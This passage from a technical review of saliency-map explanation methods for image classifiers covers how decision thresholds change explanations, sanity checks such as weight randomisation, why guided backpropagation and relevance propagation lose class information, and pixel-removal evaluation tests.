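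Explaining the distance from the threshold, S − τ, instead of the score S hardly changes the map. Gradient maps stay the same because τ is a constant, so its gradient is zero. Integrated gradients and occlusion compare two scores, so τ cancels. In a class activation map, τ becomes part of the bias, which the map leaves out. In relevance propagation, subtracting τ multiplies the whole map by (S − τ)/S, but this factor disappears when the software rescales the map for display.

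Below the threshold, that factor is negative and every sign flips. At τ = 0.9, a cat decision requires a margin of 2.20 over the dog, but the margin is only 2. A relevance map that started from the difference between these margins would give the ears −0.20 and the collar +0.10, as if the ears had counted against the cat.

### Attributing the decision instead of the score

The threshold does matter if the method explains the decision, coded as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Gradients don't help here, because the decision is flat everywhere except at the boundary, but Shapley values still work. Fernández-Loría and colleagues computed Shapley values for the decision in the example where A₃ had the largest share of the score. A₃ gets 0 and the other two features get 0.5 each, which corrects the original problem.

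They also warn that these values can stay the same when the decision rule changes. This can happen when only τ moves, as the four-patch example shows. The fur gets 0 at every threshold, and the other patches get these values:

| τ | When the user accepts "cat" | Ears | Whiskers | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Ears visible, or whiskers visible and collar masked | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| 0.85 | Ears visible, and either whiskers visible or collar masked | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
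| 0.9 | Ears and whiskers visible, and collar masked | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |

The first two rows have identical values, but masking the whiskers in the full image makes no difference to the decision at 0.7 and reverses it at 0.85.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose a different kind of explanation, which they call counterfactual. It is a set of inputs whose removal changes the decision, but removing only part of the set does not. In the four-patch example, the ears are the only such set at τ = 0.7. At τ = 0.85, the ears alone and the whiskers alone each qualify, so these explanations do change with the threshold.

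### Why the first sufficient subsets nest

Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient subsets removes pixels in the same order at every threshold τ. The threshold determines only when the search stops restoring them, so the first subset found at a lower threshold is always contained in the first subset found at a higher one.

The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let T₁ contain the last pixel removed, T₂ the last two, and so on. Each set contains the one before it, and the sets are the same at every threshold.
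2. The first sufficient subset at τ is the smallest Tⱼ whose score is at least τ.
3. Take a lower threshold, τ′. Since Tⱼ reaches τ, it also reaches τ′.
4. The search at τ′ restores pixels in the same order, so it stops at Tⱼ or earlier. Its subset is therefore part of Tⱼ.

Both searches must use the same masking and break ties in the same way, and the full image must reach the higher threshold.

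Comparing thresholds therefore takes little computation. The removal stage has already computed the score of every Tⱼ, so a single pass gives the first subset at every value of τ. For classifiers whose score is an increasing function of a weighted sum, Carter and colleagues show that the first subset consists of the features with the largest contributions, and τ determines only how many it includes.

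Later subsets need not nest. The second search starts from the pixels that the first one left over, and these depend on τ. Suppose that four patches, P, Q, R and S, add 5, 4, 3 and 3 to a score. The search finds these subsets:

| Subset | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | P | P, Q |
| Second | Q | R, S |
| Third | R, S | None |

The second subsets share no patches. A user who compared them might conclude that the classifier relies on different evidence at the higher threshold, even though each patch's contribution has not changed.

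The smallest sufficient subsets need not nest as the threshold changes, even though the subsets found by the search do. Suppose that patch A alone scores 0.75, B and C score 0.5 each alone and 0.9 together, and A with either of them scores 0.8. All three together score 0.95. The smallest sufficient subset is {A} at τ = 0.7 and {B, C} at τ = 0.85, so these subsets do not nest. The search removes A first because B and C together score more than any pair that includes A. Its first subset is therefore {B, C} at both thresholds, which is larger than necessary at τ = 0.7.

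### The four-patch example at three thresholds

The next table shows the results of applying several definitions of an explanation to the full four-patch image. F, E, W and C stand for the fur, ears, whiskers and collar. The third column lists minimal sets of patches that reach τ when the other patches are masked. The fourth lists minimal sets that reach τ regardless of which other patches are visible.

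| τ | Decision | Enough with the rest masked | Enough whatever the rest holds | Removal that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Accept | {E}; {W} | {E} | {E} |
| 0.85 | Accept | {E} | {E, W} | {E}; {W} |
| 0.9 | Reject | Not applicable | Not applicable | {C} |

At a threshold of 0.7, the sets are the ones found earlier. At 0.85, the ears are no longer enough in every case, because the probability is only 0.731 when the collar is visible and the whiskers are masked. The whiskers must also be visible to outweigh a possible collar. The whiskers alone also give 0.731 against a masked background, so they are no longer sufficient there.

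As τ rises, fewer patches are sufficient on their own for the decision and more are necessary, so whether the whiskers become more or less important depends on which definition is used. Masking them starts to change the decision at 0.85, so it would be wrong to report that they "stopped mattering" at that threshold.

At a threshold of 0.9, the user rejects the cat, and the explanation shifts to the collar. Masking the collar raises the probability to 0.953, enough to accept the cat. The collar was always evidence against the cat, with a value of −1 in the margin map, but at the lower thresholds it was too weak to affect the decision about the full image.

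The explanations change only at certain values of τ. They are the same at 0.75 as at 0.85, because no combination of visible patches has a probability between 0.731 and 0.881. The next change comes just above 0.881, where the full image no longer reaches the threshold. The last comes just above 0.953, where masking the collar is no longer enough to reach it.

### How many pixels a photograph needs

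Photographs have far more combinations of pixels, so their explanations can change at many more thresholds. Kelly and Chockler provide some evidence of how much the required area can grow. Their method looks for a set of pixels that keeps at least a fraction δ of the network's confidence on the full image. This requirement is relative, like the 90% rule in structured attention graphs.

An explanation of the label can be much smaller than an explanation of the confidence. Averaged over three networks and three datasets, about 4% of the pixels were enough to produce the original label when the rest were masked. The strictest kind of pixel set, which had to match the full image's confidence, covered about 53%.

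A ResNet-50 recognised a washbasin in one photograph with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was enough to produce the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A user with τ = 0.5 would accept the label for the photograph but reject it for an image showing only those pixels, so the set does not explain the user's decision. Kelly and Chockler introduced δ because allowing a much lower confidence can produce poor explanations.

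The difference between the two averages is not due to the threshold alone. The stricter sets also had to be necessary, meaning that masking them changed the label, and their confidence had to equal the full image's rather than be at least as high. In the washbasin photograph, an intermediate set had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the full image's. Bringing it down to 0.6 required adding pixels until the set covered 82% of the image. The 53% therefore includes some pixels that are not evidence for the class.

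The results also depend on how the search ranks the pixels, and the choice of ranking method seems to matter most when the requirement is loose. Kelly and Chockler compared their causal ranking with rankings from Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to masked copies of the image. For the label alone, the search needed 14% of the image with LIME's ranking. With Grad-CAM's, it needed about 5% on a ResNet-50 and 61% on a Swin transformer. For the strictest sets, the averages were close together, at 53%, 54% and 59%.

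A requirement based on δ can never show a decision changing from "accept" to "reject", because the full image has 100% of its own confidence and so always meets the requirement. To explain a decision made at a fixed τ, the user has to set δ for each image to τ divided by that image's confidence.

### Attributions at the decision boundary

Another way to make a heatmap reflect the decision is to measure the slope at the decision boundary instead of at the image. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that an explanation should identify the features that put the image on one side of the boundary. The natural way to identify them is to use the direction perpendicular to the boundary, called its normal.

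In a linear classifier, the inputs with a score of τ form a flat surface, w·x + b = τ. Changing τ moves this surface without tilting it, so its normal is w at every threshold. The boundary map therefore has the same direction everywhere and agrees with the ordinary gradient.

A curved or bent boundary can have different normals at different thresholds. Suppose the score is the smaller of 2x₁ and x₂ + 1, and an image has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, so its score is 5. At a threshold of 4.5, the shortest way to the boundary is to lower x₂ by 0.5, so the boundary map marks only x₂. At a threshold of 2, the shortest way is to lower x₁ by 2 rather than x₂ by 3, so the map marks only x₁. The ordinary gradient at the image marks x₂ in both cases.

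The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of many flat pieces joined at angles. The gradient at the image is reliable only if it matches the normal of the nearby boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around the image, it differs from the normal of the nearest boundary by at most λ times the distance to that boundary. An ordinary gradient map is therefore more reliable for images close to the boundary and for networks whose gradients change slowly.

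Wang and colleagues propose two maps that use the decision boundary directly. The first is the gradient of the predicted class's logit at the nearest image with a different label. The second uses that image as the baseline for integrated gradients, which also avoids having to choose a black, white or grey baseline. Finding the exact nearest image is computationally intractable for large networks, so they ran several adversarial attacks and kept the closest image they found.

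They then used 1,500 ImageNet photographs to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust version, trained against adversarial attacks. The average distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the boundary was 8.48 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for the robust one. The distance between integrated gradients with a black baseline and those with the boundary baseline was 17.07 and 0.69, respectively.

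This supports their claim that robust networks produce clear heatmaps because their gradients agree with the nearby boundary. However, the distance between two maps also shrinks when both contain smaller numbers, so if robust training reduced the gradients in general, part of the fall would come from their size rather than their direction.

On the ordinary network, 54% of the attribution in the second kind of map fell inside the annotators' box around the object, compared with 50% for integrated gradients. On the robust network, the figures were 74% and 65%. The first kind of map did no better than a plain gradient on either network. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that one piece of the boundary provides too little information. They accept that boxes are an imperfect standard, and the objection to testing explanations against object outlines also applies here.

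In this study, the boundary is fixed at the point where the top label changes. To explain a decision at a chosen threshold τ, one could use the nearest image whose class score is exactly τ as the baseline. By completeness, the attributions would then add up to the image's score minus τ. The proof suggests that these attribution maps would vary little between nearby thresholds in a robust network and could vary a lot in an ordinary one, but the study did not test this.

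### Integrated decision gradients

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, use the word "decision" in a different sense. On the path that integrated gradients follows, the class logit typically rises steeply on a short stretch and is nearly flat on the rest. The researchers call the steep stretch the decision region. They argue that slopes from the flat part mostly add noise, and so they weight each slope by how fast the output F is rising at that point:

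IDGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ × ∂F/∂α dα.

Here x′ is the baseline, and both slopes are taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Where the output is flat, the second factor is zero, so the point contributes nothing.

The method needs many sample points on the steep stretch, which may be short. It therefore first measures the output at evenly spaced points, then places most of the samples where the output rises most. In one example, 31 of the 50 samples fell in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2.

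Walker and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, using four scores based on inserting or deleting pixels in the order the map ranks them. It scored better than integrated gradients and three later variants in all twelve comparisons. On ResNet-101, for example, the deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.181 with integrated gradients to 0.108. Sampling accounts for only part of the gain, since giving ordinary integrated gradients the same uneven samples lowered its score only to 0.146.

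The weighting can break completeness even when the output never falls along the path, contrary to what Walker and colleagues say. The earlier one-input function that levels off at x = 1 is a counterexample. Its output rises by 1 between the baseline of 0 and the input of 2. On the first half of the path, the slope with respect to x is 1 and the slope along the path is 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ × 1 × 2 = 2, twice the increase in output. The weighting may well rank pixels better, but the values no longer add up to the change in the score.

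The formula also contains no τ, and the score may cross the threshold outside the decision region. If the cat probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 early on the path and then climbs slowly to 0.9, the image crosses a threshold of τ = 0.8 on the slow climb, where the method gives the slopes little weight. A variant that depends on τ would be easy to build. Left-IG, one of the methods in the comparison, stops adding up slopes once the logit reaches 90% of its final value. Stopping where the score reaches τ instead would show which pixels brought the image up to the threshold.

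### Explaining a rejection or an absence

The search for sufficient subsets applies only to images whose score reaches τ. Carter and colleagues point out that any decision can be written as a score reaching a threshold, so in principle the search can explain a rejection too. Rejecting the cat at τ = 0.9 means that the "not cat" score, 1 − p, is above 0.1. But in the four-patch example, this score is already 0.5 when every patch is masked, so the search returns nothing.

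Fernández-Loría and colleagues also treat such outcomes as defaults, for which the only explanation is often that there was not enough evidence for anything else. They allow an exception when there was evidence but something cancelled it, as when a fraud detector might approve a foreign card payment because the customer had reported a trip. At τ = 0.9, the collar likewise cancels evidence for a cat. At τ = 0.96, no removal would lead to acceptance, so the image lacks enough evidence for a cat.

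The problem is more serious for medical classifiers, because "no tumour" is often the most common result and a patient may want to know why. Chockler and Halpern argue that their definition of an explanation also covers absences. Roughly, the chosen pixels should make "no tumour" very likely, and changing some of them, along with other pixels if necessary, should change the result to "tumour".

When a condition is rare, a single pixel can meet the definition of an explanation for its absence with high probability. Almost every scan with a dark pixel where a tumour would show as light is free of tumours, because almost every scan is, and changing that pixel along with its neighbours could produce a tumour. But nobody would accept one pixel as a reason to rule out a tumour. Chockler and Halpern propose calculating the probabilities only over patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour,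 and requiring values very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

Existing tools can't explain a "no tumour" classification because they build explanations from a ranking of pixels. A tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so no pixel ranks above the others. Chockler and Halpern suggest two ways around this. One is to explain, as a radiologist might, only why the most suspicious regions are not tumours. The other is to cover the scan with a net of dark pixels, spaced too closely for the smallest detectable tumour to fit between them. The net works because tumours appear light on these scans, so it would not work for "no cat", since cats come in many colours. Chockler and Halpern did not provide a full implementation of either idea.

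*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that masking is a poor way to explain why a classifier found no tumour in a scan, because masking serves to locate a tumour. The method instead constructs a similar image that the classifier labels differently, which shows the user what would have had to be present for the classifier to find a tumour. The closer this image is to the original, the better the explanation.

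How far a score is from the threshold affects which of these explanations is useful. Suppose a classifier reports a tumour when the predicted probability is at least τ = 0.5, and it gives two scans probabilities of 0.45 and 0.01. Both results are negative. The first scan probably contains a region that raised the score, and an ordinary heatmap for the class "tumour" could show it. At τ = 0.4, the same region would help explain a positive result. For the second scan, a heatmap would have little to show, and rescaling it could make faint noise look like a finding.

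### Averages over the accepted images

Moving the threshold can also change the average of many heatmaps without changing any individual heatmap. Developers often use such averages to see what a classifier generally relies on. If they average only the accepted images' heatmaps, τ determines which images are included.

In the earlier example with ten test images, the share of accepted images that are false alarms rises from zero at τ = 0.9 to a quarter at 0.7 and a third at 0.5. If the classifier had mistaken cushions for cats, the average map would show more of the cushions as the threshold fell.

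In *Instance Explainable Temporal Network For Multivariate Timeseries*, Madiraju and Karimabadi (2020) observed this kind of shift in spacecraft data. Their network used 15 measured variables to detect a type of magnetic disturbance near the Earth, and it gave each variable an importance for each class. One component of the magnetic field was the most important variable for time windows with a disturbance, while density and temperature mattered most for windows without one.

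They averaged the importances over the test set at three operating points. They expected a low threshold to produce more false alarms, which would put more weight on density and temperature. The magnetic component became more dominant as the threshold fell towards its best value, but below that value its importance declined relative to density and temperature. Their explanation fits the second half of this pattern but not the first, because the strictest threshold has the fewest false alarms and so should have given the magnetic component the most weight. The pattern could also be partly due to chance, since there were only 83 test windows, 38 of which contained disturbances.

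There is very little direct evidence of this kind for images. Kelly and Chockler varied the confidence that a set of pixels had to keep, but they set it relative to each image and varied other conditions with it. The study of overinterpretation measured sufficient subsets at several thresholds, mainly to compare correct and incorrect classifications. Wang and colleagues used a fixed boundary, and Walker and colleagues used none. The four-patch example proves that explanations can change with τ, but it doesn't show how often or how much they change in real classifiers. Medical imaging and face verification would be good areas to study this, because the choice of operating point has serious consequences and the same scan or pair of faces can pass the threshold at one site and fail it at another.

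### What to report with an explanation

An explanation of a decision should state τ, the class score and the distance between them. For probabilities, this distance is easier to interpret in log odds, because probabilities bunch together near 1. In the four-patch example, the cat's log odds are 2, which is 1.15 above the threshold at τ = 0.7, 0.27 above it at 0.85 and 0.20 below it at 0.9. The decision at 0.85 is much less secure than the one at 0.7, although the user accepts the cat both times and the heatmap is identical.

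The report should also give results at several thresholds, including at least one on each side of the score. Where possible, it should list the values of τ at which the explanation changes, since evenly spaced thresholds can miss them. For sufficient subsets, it should specify the masking method and whether the subset is sufficient only when the rest of the image is masked or regardless of what the rest contains. If a tool uses a relative requirement such as δ, the report should convert it to an absolute score so that readers can compare it with τ.

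Reports on averaged heatmaps should also state the operating point, the number of accepted images, and how many of those were false alarms. Separate averages for correct acceptances and false alarms would be better still, because readers could then tell whether two sites' averages differ because of the evidence in the images or because of the mix of images each site accepted.

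## Do heatmaps depend on what the model learned?

Reporting τ and the class score beside a heatmap helps only if the heatmap depends on the classifier that produced the score, and some heatmaps barely do. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output looks strikingly like several popular kinds of heatmap. The outline of a bird seems a reasonable explanation of the label "bird", so a user can't tell by looking whether the classifier influenced the heatmap.

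### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the heatmaps of the same image before and after. The cascading version randomises the layers cumulatively, from last to first, and makes a new heatmap after each one. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others.

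The second check is to shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network on them until it fits more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only memorise the labels, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how the images relate to the labels.

The researchers compared maps in four ways:

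- Spearman rank correlation of the signed values, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels;
- the same correlation after dropping the signs;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps window by window;
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

Unrelated random maps score close to zero on all four measures. But the two rank correlations can give opposite results. If randomisation reversed the sign of every value in a map, the signed correlation would be −1 and the unsigned one would be 1.

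They tested an Inception network trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with these results:

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate areas |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change at once, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the outline remains |
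| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed when the weights were random. For an X-ray used to estimate a child's bone age, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for a trained network as for one with entirely random weights.

The outline that remains in the third row comes from the image, because the black background of a handwritten digit is zero and stays zero when multiplied by the gradient, whatever the weights are. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the image by random numbers instead of the gradient, the structure of the image still dominated the product.

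Part of the result for guided backpropagation was wrong. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the maps still did not change when the last layer of VGG-16, which computes the class logits, was random.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

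Even an ordinary gradient can trace edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across a grey image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the active units among the nine nearby. In a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the gradient changes because different units are active.

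Guided backpropagation goes further because it alters the gradient. On the way back through each ReLU, it sets negative values to zero. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out the effect in a random network with one convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer. Over a small image patch y, the map is

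Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ·y > 0,

where wᵢ is a filter and vᵢ is the weight that connects it, at that position, to the class logit. A filter responds to the patch only if it leans in the patch's direction, and the average of many random filters that do so points in the direction of y. The ordinary gradient multiplies them by values of vᵢ that are negative as often as positive, so they cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative values. What remains is close to a positive average of the filters, which reproduces the patch, and the patches together reproduce the image. The class makes no difference, because it enters only through vᵢ.

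The argument holds only when there are many filters relative to the size of a patch, so the effect should depend on convolution. Nie and colleagues confirmed this with random networks. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat with 256 convolutional filters, but only noise in a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. On a smaller picture, even 70,000 hidden units gave a less clear image than 64 filters.

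In a trained network the recovery is only partial. The first layer's filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges are lost, and later layers remove more. The rest of the theory is less rigorous for trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that all neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer yield nearly the same map, because the weights of two randomly chosen neurons had similar histograms, but neurons with the same histogram can connect to quite different features. Their experiments are more convincing. With trained convolutional layers and random fully connected layers, the map looked almost the same as with the whole network trained. When they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

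### How relevance can lose the class

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation fail for a different reason. The z⁺ rule passes relevance back only along positive contributions. The related methods deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation use this rule, as do Gu and colleagues in the layers above the first.

Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer, and each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to that neuron's neighbor. The cat's relevance starts entirely on the left neuron and the dog's entirely on the right.

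| Layers passed | Cat: left, right | Dog: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

Each layer mixes the relevance and no later layer separates it again, so after five layers the two maps are nearly equal. Negative relevance can prevent this. If each neuron passed 150% of its relevance straight down and −50% across, the total would still be conserved, but the difference between the classes would double at every layer.

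Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class or the weights of the last layers can then change only the heatmap's scale or sign, and rescaling for display removes the difference in scale.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far this convergence goes in practice. They passed pairs of random relevance vectors back from a late layer of VGG-16 or ResNet-50 and recorded the cosine of the angle between the results. It reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified methods. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline image, and the basic proportional rule, which in simple ReLU networks equals gradient times input. DeepLIFT treats positive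 and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other. When they removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence for their explanation.

It also contradicts Gu and colleagues, who attributed the similarity between maps for different classes to inactive ReLUs and max-pooling. Their contrastive method subtracts one converged map from another and enlarges the very small difference that remains. For one photograph, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the absolute differences between them added up to 0.000371.

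The matrix argument does not cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a theory meant to cover it, based on how the propagated values come to align with the input. Under this theory, randomising weights changes the map only if it destroys the alignment.

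### Signs, scaling and noise

Whether a method passes can depend on how the experimenter prepares the maps. Integrated gradients failed the weight test when its maps were unsigned, but Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that it passes if the maps keep their signs (reported in Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*). The original signed correlations agree with this reply, since they fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When a method's signs carry meaning, dropping them removes the part of the map that changed.

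Keeping the signs can instead overstate how much a map changed. Random weights in the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z⁺ map without altering its pattern, which a signed correlation would have counted as a complete change. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each new map with both the original and its negative, and used the higher similarity.

Scaling also matters. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to run between −1 and 1, which discards the total of the map's values that integrated gradients is designed to preserve. They argue that this total has no effect on how people see a map. That is a fair defence if the test only concerns how maps look, but a change in the total is also a change in the explanation.

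Binder and colleagues found a more basic problem in SSIM. For each window of two maps A and B, one factor of the index is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in that window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, maps with a covariance of 0.5 score 0.5 on this factor, while two windows of unrelated noise score 0. A program that ignored both image and network and drew random dots would therefore do extremely well. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps them on this test for a reason unrelated to their accuracy.

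The original results contain a sign of this problem. Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but its SSIM scores stayed as high as those of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so two of them can easily vary together within an SSIM window.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. Binder and colleagues treat the resulting network as a trained lower part, which extracts features, and a random upper part. If the lower part does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever the upper part's weights, so a faithful map must give it zero relevance before and after randomisation. They made relevance maps for VGG-16 before and after randomising the layers above the twelfth. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stood out in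 both sets of maps, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed blank.

Strong features also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups of activations, equal in number, and those in the first group are at least ten times as strong as those in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Binder and colleagues prove this for one neuron, and their maps suggest that something similar holds for whole networks.

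Randomising weights in a ResNet may hardly affect the output, because skip connections carry features past each block unchanged. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late convolution left the thousand logits strongly correlated with their original values. A faithful heatmap should then change little, so the randomisation test would wrongly count against it.

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did badly in tests that randomise the model's weights, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at picking regions that lowered the class probability when blurred. Several of the researchers had helped to develop relevance propagation, but their argument does not depend on which method it favours. They accept that an explanation should respond to the weights, but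 object to ranking methods by how much their explanations respond.

Their argument explains why maps keep some similarity, but it does not refute the criticism of the z⁺ rule. Sixt and colleagues also changed the target class to a random one while leaving every weight in place. The maps before and after the change had an SSIM very close to 1 for the converging methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. Skip connections and random top layers cannot explain that gap.

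### Tasks with planted evidence

The choice of images can also determine the result. Most ImageNet photographs show one centred object, and a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network may respond to that object because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so their heatmaps can look alike even if the explanation method works. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) describes the task as a confounder because it determines both the trained network and the images used to test it.

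They designed tasks in which they knew where the evidence was, and compared the ordinary gradient with guided backpropagation:

- **Half-digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For complete digits, the guided backpropagation map now clearly differed from a random network's.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to read the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. The maps marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
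- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only the picture from the first of two groups of classes determined the label. After further training, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy, and its maps marked the espresso alone. Maps from a random network, and from the same network before the further training, marked both pictures.

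Both methods therefore revealed the planted evidence in the published examples, but these are a small selection judged by eye, and the study gives no similarity scores for them. The third task also favoured guided backpropagation. Baboons never determined a label, so training could teach the convolutional layers to filter them out, and Nie and colleagues' theory predicts that the map would then redraw only what was left. A harder test would use images containing two objects that the network had learned to recognise, and produce a map for each.

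In these planted tasks, only one cue could solve the problem, and the researchers knew where to look. But with the shortcuts that worry developers, such as a copyright tag on a photograph of a horse, the network may use both the tag and the horse as evidence. The results show that a map can mark a cue the network has to rely on, but they don't show how often a user would discover an unexpected one.

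*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a method that fails the weight test may still depend on the weights in other settings. The failure may show only that, for that method and task, the network's design is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation.

### Revised tests and vision transformers

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) proposes two new versions of the weight test to address the problems with noise and similarity scores. The smooth version reduces the effect of noise by sampling. The efficient version measures how much more complex the map becomes after randomisation. It doesn't measure the similarity between maps, so it avoids the bias of SSIM. Maps of random dots would not score well, because they would be equally complex before and after randomisation. The researchers report that both versions make the test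 more reliable, and they develop them further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Neither version addresses the choice of task.

The original test is still used on newer networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer designed so that users can interpret its output patch by patch. The researchers randomised HiT's layers from the last towards the first and compared the maps before and after, using absolute rank correlation and absolute Pearson correlation. Both correlations were low, though Pearson was higher. The researchers infer that the marked regions are what the model sees, but the test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

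### What a failure or a pass justifies

Failing a randomisation test is evidence against a method if the randomisation substantially changed the class score, the comparison treated signs in a way that suits the method, and the image contained something the trained network should ignore. If the score changed little, a faithful map should stay much the same. If the image contained nothing to ignore, the map for a random network can highlight the right object because there is nothing else to highlight.

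The case against guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule is strong because several kinds of evidence agree. Their maps change little with the weights of the last layers or with the target class, and there is a mathematical reason in each case. The last layers turn features into class scores, so a map that barely depends on them cannot explain why "cat" reached τ and "dog" did not. Such a map may still be useful for other purposes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that local, low-level features may be enough to show signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the disease affects the whole brain and there is little evidence against it in the image.

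Passing the weight randomisation test shows much less about a heatmap method than failing it does. Random dots pass, and so does Grad-CAM on most measures, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that Grad-CAM can mark pixels the network cannot use. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the weights affects the map at all. Choosing between two methods that both pass requires changing the pixels each method marks and measuring how the class score changes.

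## Do the highlighted pixels drive the prediction?

A heatmap ranks the pixels of an image, and anyone who can run the classifier can test the ranking by removing pixels. Removing the highest-ranked pixels should lower the class score quickly, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should hardly change it. Randomisation tests show only whether a map depends on the network's weights, while removal tests compare the map with what the network does. But the results of removal tests depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels, and different tests often rank the same methods differently.

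### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

The oldest removal test is pixel flipping. Bach and colleagues applied it to handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, by inverting one pixel at a time. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) gives the general procedure:

1. Rank the pixels by their values in the heatmap.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixel with zero or a random value, and record the class score.
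3. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier replacements in place.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs by replacing regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours. If f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the score after k replacements, their measure is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L,

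averaged over all images. AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve, and a larger value means that the score fell faster. They replaced 100 regions, about 16% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of them had helped to develop, did best on all three. Gradient maps did worse than a random order on one dataset, whose photographs came from a different collection than the classifier's training images.

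Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most widely used versions. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve as the same pixels are added to a blurred copy of the image, so higher is better. The confidence-drop test that Williamson and colleagues applied to CASE uses a single point on a deletion curve, where 5% of the pixels have been removed.

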